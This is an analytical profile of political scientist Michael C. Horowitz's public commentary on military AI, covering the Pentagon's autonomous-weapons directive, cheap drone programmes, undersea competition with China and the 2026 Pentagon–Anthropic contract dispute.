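# Michael C. Horowitz's interviews, podcasts and testimony on military AI

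## Speaking for the Pentagon: rules for autonomous weapons, 2022 to 2024

Michael C. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how armed forces adopt new technology. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, introduced the idea of "adoption capacity", a military's ability to pay for a new technology and reorganise itself to use it. In 2018 he discussed AI and the balance of power on a podcast of the *Texas National Security Review*, an academic journal. He joined the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) in April 2022 as the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which covered AI, hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and biotechnology. The Pentagon later merged that office with the one that plans future forces, and Horowitz ran the combined office as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. He has since returned to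 Penn and, according to the university's *Rules of Engagement*, again directs Perry World House, a centre for global policy.

As an official, Horowitz spoke about military AI mostly to explain Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He discussed it with trade reporters in 2022, briefed the press when a revised version came out in January 2023, and took questions the next month at an event held by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank (*Under Control*, 2023). His fullest account is *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an interview on 9 January 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, had also worked on AI in the Pentagon. Horowitz had run the policy's revision and was speaking for the department on all these occasions, so his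 reassurances need checking against the directive's text.

Military AI covers much more than weapons. Horowitz told Allen that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like any particular device, and that many of its military uses are clerical, such as gathering files for the boards that decide Army promotions. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected. Many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to their targets after launch, are semi-autonomous.

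These definitions come from the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both depend on who picks the target, not on whether the weapon uses AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for radar emitters, arguably qualified as autonomous long before modern machine learning.

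### Why the Pentagon revised the directive

The Pentagon reopened the directive, first issued in November 2012, because department rules require officials to revise, reissue or cancel every directive after ten years, as Horowitz explained at a 2022 event covered by DefenseScoop. He saw gaps to fill because the 2012 text predated the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its Chief Digital and AI Office, which works to spread AI through the department. But he expected to keep the substance. ExecutiveGov quoted him as saying that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound", and at the January 2023 briefing he called the result "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

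A year later he gave Allen a blunter reason for the revision, which was meant to clarify what the policy allows. People outside the Pentagon thought it was "maybe building killer robots in the basement", and some staff inside were so confused that they believed the directive banned autonomous weapons, either in general or with certain characteristics. Horowitz stressed that the directive bans nothing. It requires certain autonomous weapons to go through an extra review by senior leaders, on top of the testing and legal checks that every weapon faces.

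Critics saw the same facts as a bad sign. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision might seem to add layers of control but was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* also warned that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons.

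Horowitz would probably not have disputed Klare's point that if officers had been avoiding autonomous weapons because they thought the rules forbade them, correcting that mistake removes a restraint. He also had a military reason for wanting it removed, because autonomy is one way to keep a drone useful when the enemy jams its radio link, as Russia and Ukraine constantly do to each other. The dispute is about whether the review that remains is strict enough.

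### Which weapons need approval, and from whom

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Allen joked that the Pentagon should call this the "astonishingly senior review process". Horowitz agreed that it was "a huge bureaucratic lift" and said this showed how seriously the department took the matter.

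"Formal development" starts later than the phrase suggests. In smaller programmes it begins only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of research and early design before any senior official has to agree. "Fielding" covers any operational use, including that of prototypes.

At the development stage, the officials look at designs and plans. They must satisfy themselves, for example, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it cannot. They also check how the design handles risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the fielding stage, testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's likely countermeasures, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram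 it quickly if it misbehaves. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission or expected targets later change substantially.

A working group of lawyers, testers, AI officials and military staff supports the reviewers and can advise a service on whether its weapon needs the review. Requests go to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, who was Horowitz when the revision came out.

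Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
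- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

In the CSIS interview Horowitz mentioned only base defence, which is the easiest exemption to justify because nobody has time to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons looks more consequential, because it depends on intended use as well as on what the machine can do. Just Security gives the example of the defence company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Such a weapon can stay in the semi-autonomous category through policy and habit. The directive forbids commanders to use it outside that category without fresh approval, so the safeguard depends on military discipline rather than on the hardware.

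The category's boundary is also unclear. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether a human has still selected the tanks that the drones then search for.

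### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", its best-known phrase. This requirement applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from the senior review.

The phrase cannot require a human to approve each attack, because the same document defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further intervention. The judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides to use a particular weapon in a particular place, knowing how it behaves. The belief that a human must approve each attack is one of the misunderstandings that Horowitz set out to clear up in 2023, but it has survived inside the Pentagon. Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials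 themselves cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Just Security notes that the "appropriate" standard has no formal or agreed definition, and that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting. That is reasonable, since defending a ship against missiles calls for a different amount of judgment than using a drone to hunt vehicles near a town. But without a definition, outsiders have nothing specific to hold the Pentagon to.

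The 2023 wording may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the most recent update. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, though it may have issued one without announcing it.

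In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz wrote that the ordered update made sense given the pace of the technology and might make the document easier for the public to follow, but that everything depended on the contents. Congress may write the document's key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law regardless. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. As NOTUS observed, the draft does not spell out what the phrase requires, so the vagueness would carry over into law.

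### Why a military would want safe weapons

Horowitz defended the directive with an argument about incentives, which he returned to several times in the CSIS interview. Commanders will not want to use a weapon that behaves unpredictably, because they cannot trust it, and a weapon that nobody wants to use adds nothing to the force. As he put it, "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work." By this reasoning, the Pentagon has its own reasons to insist on safety, stronger than those of any outside critic, and the senior review looks more like quality control than a concession to activists.

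This argument is persuasive about accidents. A weapon that hits its own side or is wasted on decoys is bad by any military standard, and the officers who have to fight alongside it will be the first to object. The argument also explains why a defence ministry would impose such a slow procedure on itself when no treaty required it.

Reliability does much less to prevent harm that a military intends or is willing to accept. Allen asked what it would mean if autonomous weapons appeared in the war in Ukraine. Horowitz said that US concerns about a Russian autonomous weapon would probably arise not "inherently because it was autonomous", but from how Russia was already fighting. Allen added that a force that intentionally bombs hospitals with remotely piloted weapons would presumably do the same with autonomous ones. In reply, Horowitz cited a separate US commitment, to international humanitarian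 law, which he called "ironclad" whether or not a weapon is autonomous.

Even for a law-abiding military, "safe" is a matter of degree. In the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A military that is losing a war may accept more failures than it would in peacetime testing. When Allen remarked that a remotely piloted weapon whose link is jammed is either useless or autonomous, Horowitz answered, "Exactly." A commander in that position might sensibly prefer a weapon that sometimes picks the wrong target to one that cannot fight at all, and would then be following the same incentive that Horowitz relies on. Cheap, expendable drones, which the Pentagon was then trying to buy by the thousand through its Replicator programme, also encourage tolerance of failures, since losing a few to malfunction costs little.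 The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

This worry extends beyond opponents of autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* in June 2026 that three months was enough for modest changes to the directive but too short for a proper overhaul. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said. A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if a new version compressed testing. Pressure for speed has since grown. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon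 wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to reach initial capability by October 2027.

Secrecy makes the argument difficult to test. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), and Horowitz had given the outlet a similar answer that summer. The department has obvious reasons not to tell an enemy how a weapon performed in tests, but outsiders then have to take the strictness of the reviews on trust. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

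Some later evidence weighs against the theory. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Departing from a guideline is much less serious than fielding a dangerous weapon. But if self-interest alone were enough to make programmes follow the guidelines, such departures should be rare, especially in peacetime development.

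Horowitz told NOTUS in June 2026 that possible changes to the directive did not worry him much, because he still trusted the military to put reliability first. But in the same interview he urged Congress to pass a law making humans central to decisions about the use of force. The two positions are consistent if self-interest gives a military reason to want weapons that work, but no particular reason to keep a person responsible for what they do.

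### The Political Declaration

Horowitz applied the same reasoning to diplomacy. In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of norms. The launch took place in The Hague during the first REAIM summit, part of a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. Penn credits Horowitz with writing the declaration, but he described it to Allen as a collaboration across the US government.

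He said that states endorsing the declaration commit themselves to international humanitarian law, appropriate testing and evaluation, and other "good governance mechanisms" of a kind that Pentagon policy sets out in much more detail. The declaration therefore added little to US policy. Its purpose was to bring other militaries up to a similar standard as they bought similar technology.

Allen thought that 47 other countries had signed. Horowitz corrected him, saying that the total was now 51, including the United States, and that he was proud the signatories went beyond "the usual suspects". By 27 November 2024 the total had reached 58, including Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had not joined.

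When Allen asked about Russia and China, Horowitz argued that every country has a reason to sign the declaration, because none wants systems that behave unpredictably or raise the risk of miscalculation. He hoped that they all would sign. He also welcomed the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023 to resume talks between their militaries and to discuss AI safety, and he invited all nuclear-armed states to promise human involvement in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia and China had not signed the declaration by the end of 2024. They may well want reliable weapons for the reasons Horowitz gave, but they can test their weapons carefully without signing an American document or telling anyone.

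Many campaigners and governments wanted legally binding rules. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch urged Washington to work for one. Horowitz made a more practical case for norms. He believed all states could support them, whether or not they ever built an autonomous weapon, and militaries would remain free to use autonomy where it helps.

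The norms have done better on participation. The declaration collected 58 endorsements in under two years, while Just Security reported in July 2026 that the UN's goal remained unmet, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. But the Harvard clinic counted the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Britain among the countries that had consistently resisted negotiating a treaty since talks began in 2014. Because Washington promoted the voluntary option while helping to block the binding one, the treaty's lack of progress is weak evidence that norms were the better idea.

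## Cheap precise weapons and slow adoption: interviews and testimony, 2025 to March 2026

After leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz talked less about the rules for autonomous weapons and more about whether the United States would field enough of them. His central idea was "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. He explained it to a general audience in November 2025 in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where he is a senior fellow.

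For decades the United States relied on accuracy instead of numbers. In the Second World War, a dozen bombers might each drop dozens of bombs to destroy one factory. By the 1990s and the war on terrorism, planners could aim one missile at one window. Horowitz said this worked well in those conflicts but left the country with a small force of very expensive weapons, which it would soon use up in a war with a major power.

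He named three causes of the change since then: advances in AI and autonomy, the spread of precision guidance (about 50 years old), and commercial manufacturing. Together they let almost any country, and some militant groups, hit targets accurately from a distance. The weapons do not have to be as good as an American Tomahawk cruise missile to matter.

His main example was the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attacked US ships for almost two years. They used drones he called "flying lawnmowers", which cost $20,000 to perhaps $50,000 each. The Navy shot them down with missiles that cost $2 million each, 40 to 100 times as much as the drones.

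The ratio leaves out the value of the ship and its crew, and protecting them makes firing the missile the right choice every time. Horowitz granted that a rich country can afford such exchanges in a small conflict, but he worried about a war with China or Russia. The 2026 war with Iran has since lent his concern some support. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the US campaign caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" of munitions.

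### How much AI the weapons need

Horowitz appeared in 2025 on ChinaTalk, a podcast hosted by Jordan Schneider, with Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*. "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons," Horowitz said. Joshi described the much narrower job that the software in these weapons does.

Joshi's example was the small Ukrainian attack drone that a pilot flies through video goggles. Jamming often cuts the video link just before impact. Elite pilots hit their targets up to 75% of the time, but average ones only 15 to 20%. Newer drones recognise the target and steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, or sometimes the last two kilometres. Joshi put their hit rate above 80%, after about 30 minutes of training. An average pilot would then need just over one drone per hit instead of five to seven. The 80% figure came from his contacts with the developers, who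 have an interest in quoting good results, but even half that rate would be at least double an average pilot's.

A weapon that recognises a tank and flies into it needs far less computing than a large language model, so a lead in frontier AI does little to stop an enemy from getting one. Horowitz also doubted that such weapons would need to fly in swarms. Drones that coordinate must exchange signals, which an enemy can jam or hack. He thought one person might instead oversee about 50 weapons that each fly the last two kilometres on their own. Their classification under Directive 3000.09 would depend on whether that person had already chosen the targets.

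### Adoption and the race to general AI

If almost everyone can get the technology, the advantage goes to whoever reorganises around it best. Horowitz gave the example of Prussia, which defeated France in 1870 with the help of railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia invented none of them but worked out tactics that used them well. Britain, by contrast, invented the aircraft carrier but treated it as a spotter for battleships. Horowitz's 2010 book calls the ability to reorganise in this way "adoption capacity".

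He applied the same reasoning to advanced AI, which he thinks could eventually change warfare more than precise mass has. He told Schneider that American companies might lead the world in breakthroughs while the US government lagged in using them, and that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster. He gave the Pentagon's progress with new technology a "C+ to B-" when asked to grade it on the Council's podcast.

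Horowitz argued that AI competition is likely to be "a marathon rather than a sprint". He accepted that inventing something first can bring a large advantage. Stealth aircraft gave the United States one because they were expensive and complicated and had no civilian market. Frontier AI is also expensive, but its civilian market is enormous. He argued that the commercial rewards, much larger than anything a military could offer, will keep several companies competing, so a country that falls behind can catch up.

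Others expect the first country or company to reach general AI (roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) to lock out everyone else. Schneider attributed a similar view to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Alex Wang, the founder of Scale AI. He said they compare general AI to the Manhattan Project. The best argument for expecting a lock-out is that such a system could do AI research itself, so the leader's models would help build better ones and its lead would grow.

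Horowitz answered that this view assumes a single moment when general AI arrives, and that it treats a technical breakthrough as if a government had already adopted it. He agreed that something like "10,000 Einsteins who don't get tired" would produce major discoveries, perhaps in batteries, stealth materials or ocean sensors, but nobody can predict which would come when.

Schneider also asked whether a country might attack a rival that was close to building general AI. Horowitz said the attacker would have to believe that general AI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it could see the rival's progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when. It would also be starting a war with a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If it had any doubt, it would probably wait and try to catch up.

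This is a good argument against a surprise attack, because a leader would need near-certainty to take such a risk. It is less reassuring about a lock-out, which governments should prepare for even if they think it only fairly likely.

China remains fairly close behind the United States, by the Pentagon's estimate. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States led China by six to 12 months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He said the latest government evaluation had found the lead growing by a few months. Michael accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which he described as copying them for a fraction of the price.

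So far, nobody has locked China out, and distillation is the kind of catching up we would expect if Horowitz is right. But distillation works only while American companies let outsiders use their best models. If they kept those models private and their lead kept growing, the lock-out view would look much stronger.

### What Replicator delivered

Replicator, the Pentagon's programme for buying cheap drones quickly, is a direct test of how fast the department can adopt them. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, with the goal of fielding thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months. In his January 2024 interview at CSIS, Horowitz said the programme was on track.

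Replicator missed the target. According to DefenseScoop (2025), officials suggested that US forces had received hundreds of drones by the deadline. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Congressional Research Service also put the total in the hundreds, though the Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. T.S. Allen, who had run the drone effort at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, still called it "mission accomplished". Aviation Today (2025) quoted him as saying that thousands more were on contract and that drones were still coming off the assembly line when he left. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had also changed how the department buys such weapons. These claims may be true, but the forecast was about drones delivered to troops.

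In November 2025 Horowitz said that Replicator had produced "some successes", and that critics had questioned both its technology and its budget. He had argued inside the Pentagon for ten times the money. He thought the large budget law that Congress passed in 2025 funded much of what he wanted, including low-cost cruise missiles and AI testing, but he was less sure that the Pentagon would follow through.

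The Pentagon has since asked for far more than ten times as much. It folded Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and requested $54.6 billion for the group in 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That is about 240 times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covered "all unmanned efforts", so some of the increase may come from gathering existing work under one heading. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of it:

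- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems;
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones;
- $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack;
- $4.5 billion for software that helps machines work together;
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel.

Less than a third of this money would buy drones or other uncrewed systems, and most of the total may never arrive. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget request. The rest depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The White House wanted $350 billion for defence from that bill. House Republicans offered $60 billion in July, Mesa reported, and the Senate did not vote on a budget framework before the midterm elections. By 19 November Republicans had given up hope of passing the package, according to *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress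 in January.

The regular $1 billion alone would still more than quadruple the group's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the regular request across several areas, including drones, so drone programmes may also gain from that money. The committee warned that one-time funding would not be enough. Horowitz made a similar point on ChinaTalk, blaming slow adoption partly on budgeting systems and on relations between Congress and the executive.

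Pentagon leaders now share much of Horowitz's thinking. The November 2026 memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent obtained, includes "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in October that the department would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack weapons this year and millions later. The Army has a more specific plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Given Replicator's record, deliveries will be better evidence of progress than these targets.

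### Testimony on undersea warfare

In early 2026 Horowitz took these arguments to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. The commission's 2 March hearing, *Part of Your World* (2026), dealt with undersea competition. Horowitz submitted written testimony dated 27 February and spoke by video link.

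Horowitz had never testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, according to the short biography it published. The commission advises Congress but is not a congressional committee. The biography lists no testimony to Congress itself.

AI was only part of his subject. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, argued that China is looking for ways around America's advantage in nuclear submarines, chiefly through underwater drones and a large network of sensors. He compared China's biggest drone design with the largest American one and with Australia's Ghost Shark:

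| | China's extra-extra-large drone | US Orca | Australia's Ghost Shark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 m | 26 m | 12 m |
| Speed | 37 km/h (claimed) | 15 km/h | 13 km/h |
| Range | 18,500 km | 12,000 km | 1,600 km |
| Missions include | surveillance, mines, launching torpedoes and smaller drones | surveillance, minelaying, attacking ships and submarines | surveillance, strike, hunting submarines |

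By autumn 2025 China was testing two designs of this size in the South China Sea. Horowitz wrote that the United States had no comparable programme, but that it was unclear whether the Chinese drones matched their description on paper. Australia's navy is already receiving early Ghost Sharks, and Horowitz told the commission that the small Australian drone should be a "role model" and a wake-up call for Washington.

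AI matters most in China's "Transparent Ocean" project, which aims to track American submarines. The plan has five layers: listening equipment on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that combines their data. Chinese military writers call the software the "Deep Blue Brain". It is meant to identify a target from scattered readings quickly enough for Chinese forces to attack it. Horowitz noted that the US military wants to use AI in the same way, and thought it should. The Chinese system is still being researched and prototyped.

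He doubted that the ocean would ever become truly transparent. Radio barely travels through water, so a sensor that detects a submarine may be unable to report it in time. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that connecting detection to action was proving the hardest part for both countries. China has better prospects in confined waters close to home, where it can "flood the zone" with sensors. In his opening statement, he said China wanted to "turbocharge" the project with quantum sensors, which could pick up the tiny magnetic disturbances a passing submarine causes. Under questioning, he agreed that these were at least 10 to 15 years from producing useful results.

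More worryingly, Horowitz claimed that China tolerates more risk when it fields new weapons. He said it will accept "the 80 percent solution" and improve the next version, while the United States insists on quality and waits. His evidence was that China had improved its missiles quickly over several generations. That makes the claim plausible for underwater drones but does not establish it, particularly since he acknowledged that public information about them was limited. Mike Studeman, a retired admiral on the same panel, said that anyone predicting the undersea balance a few years ahead was "skating on very thin ice".

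The claim also complicates Horowitz's argument from 2024 that every military wants weapons that behave predictably. The two are consistent if China's imperfect drones are noisy or short of range, but less so if the drones cannot reliably tell a warship from a ferry. Horowitz himself had urged the United States on the Council's podcast to take more risk with cheap weapons, because it would soon replace them anyway. That advice is sensible when a faulty drone is likely to sink or miss, but even a cheap drone can start a crisis if it attacks the wrong ship.

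He made several recommendations in his answers, though his written testimony had no list of them. He suggested building Ghost Shark in larger numbers with Australia and perhaps Japan, and using the extra production to strengthen allies such as the Philippines. He said yacht yards could build small uncrewed surface vessels while the main shipyards worked through their backlog. He wanted the Navy to combine a few advanced ships and submarines with many cheap systems, and called for more research funding for quantum sensing.

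He also proposed simple autonomous weapons, "slightly fancier" than naval mines, that the Navy could place underwater in advance and activate in a crisis. Autonomy is useful underwater because communication is poor, but the Navy might struggle to switch the weapons off for the same reason if the crisis passed. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the Navy's submarine forces, had told the commission that morning that the Navy would not deploy fully autonomous systems at scale until it was fully confident in how they would behave.

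## Human responsibility for force: interviews on the Anthropic dispute, spring 2026

Horowitz discussed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, on three podcasts in March 2026. He explained why the dispute arose in Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026) on 4 March, two days after the undersea hearing. He discussed it again in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* on ChinaTalk the next day, and in The Road to Accountable AI's *Michael Horowitz, UPenn* (2026), released on 26 March. He also explained what he thinks a human must do to be responsible for an attack, which Directive 3000.09 leaves vague.

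### The contract dispute

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon at first accepted this. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions.

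In early 2026 the Pentagon decided that future AI contracts must permit "all lawful uses" and pressed Anthropic to drop its limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave this account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and called the government's record of reasons "slim".

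Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two different statutes. In the summer the California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

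On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Horowitz called the affair "personalities and politics masquerading as a policy dispute". As he understood it, the trouble began after US forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Someone at Anthropic asked Palantir, whose software gives the military access to Claude, whether the military had used the model in the operation. The Pentagon took offence at the question. Horowitz knew of no current or planned project that Anthropic had objected to.

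Horowitz thought the Pentagon and Anthropic each had a reasonable view of what it was buying or selling. Lockheed does not tell the Pentagon which countries it may use an F-35 against, so a software company that sets conditions looks presumptuous to the Pentagon. Anthropic sees AI as a service that it constantly updates and has to stay involved in. Neither side trusted the other to behave well in the future.

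The appeals court's reasoning fits this diagnosis. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Horowitz's legal forecast has been less accurate. He said he was no lawyer, but that many people doubted the designation would survive in court. So far, one of the two designations has survived.

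He also called the dispute "needless", because the Pentagon was not trying to put Claude in a weapon. This argument is less convincing, because contract limits exist mainly to govern future requests. The Pentagon was willing to break with a supplier it was relying on in the war with Iran rather than accept these limits. It may have cared only about the principle that vendors don't set conditions, but refusing the limits also left it free to ask for autonomous weapons later, which is what Anthropic was worried about.

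### Forty years of autonomy in weapons

Horowitz thought people in the public argument overlooked how much autonomy weapons already have. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, has been in service since about 1980. When many missiles arrive at once, an operator can switch on an algorithm that finds and shoots them. He told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

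His other example was a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar over the horizon launches the missile, which later turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Horowitz still considers such weapons much better than the area bombing of the Second World War that preceded them.

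The two examples fall into different Pentagon categories. The Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system, while Horowitz, on ChinaTalk, classed the missile as semi-autonomous because the pilot has a particular target in mind. Both are evidence that militaries have long accepted a gap between a human decision and an impact, but not that they have long let machines search for targets over wide areas.

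Software now makes such searches practical. Horowitz described a drone with an image classifier trained on pictures of Russian tanks. It flies to an area, examines objects one by one, and attacks when it finds a match. The Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through jamming over the last kilometre may carry a similar library of permitted targets. Ukrainians have also tried controlling drones through kilometres of fibre-optic cable, but somebody can cut it. He expected a war with China to pose the same problem on a larger scale, since US forces might lose their satellites.

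The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) draws a different lesson from the same history in a paper on AI and warfare. The older weapons follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace a failure afterwards. A modern classifier learns its rules from examples and can be wrong with high confidence about scenes unlike them. ARI cites the Pentagon's Maven image-recognition software, which had learned from imagery of Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine.

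Horowitz described the tank-hunting algorithm as "deterministic", which sounds closer to the older kind. A deterministic program gives the same answer every time it is given the same image. That helps with testing, but it doesn't let a commander predict what the program will do with an untested image, such as one of a burnt-out tank with a tractor parked behind it.

Even rule-based weapons have killed the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Later in the war, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" only as a preparation. He did not know or had forgotten that this would make the system fire by itself, and it shot down another friendly aircraft.

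The Patriot cases are a serious problem for Horowitz's reassurances. The crews were trained, answered for their actions, and had strong reason to want a reliable weapon, but they still did not understand what it would do. Horowitz did acknowledge that accidents will happen whenever militaries adopt new technology, as they have for hundreds of years.

### Why not Claude?

Horowitz's "public service announcement" for Anthropic was to stop saying "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's term is "autonomous weapon system", and he said nobody knows what "fully" adds. Anthropic might have meant any weapon that picks its own targets, including the Phalanx, or only machines that hunt people. The definition Ball gave Mounk was a weapon that can identify, track and kill human targets without any human intervention. That is much narrower than the Pentagon's category, which also covers weapons that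 shoot only at missiles.

Horowitz was right that a contract needs a definition, but "fully autonomous" can have a specific meaning. ARI credits him and Paul Scharre, another specialist in autonomous weapons, with a scale that separates supervised autonomous weapons, which a person can stop, from fully autonomous ones, which nobody can correct in time. The directive's definition covers both, so someone who accepts the Phalanx but objects to a drone that nobody can recall needs another term to distinguish them.

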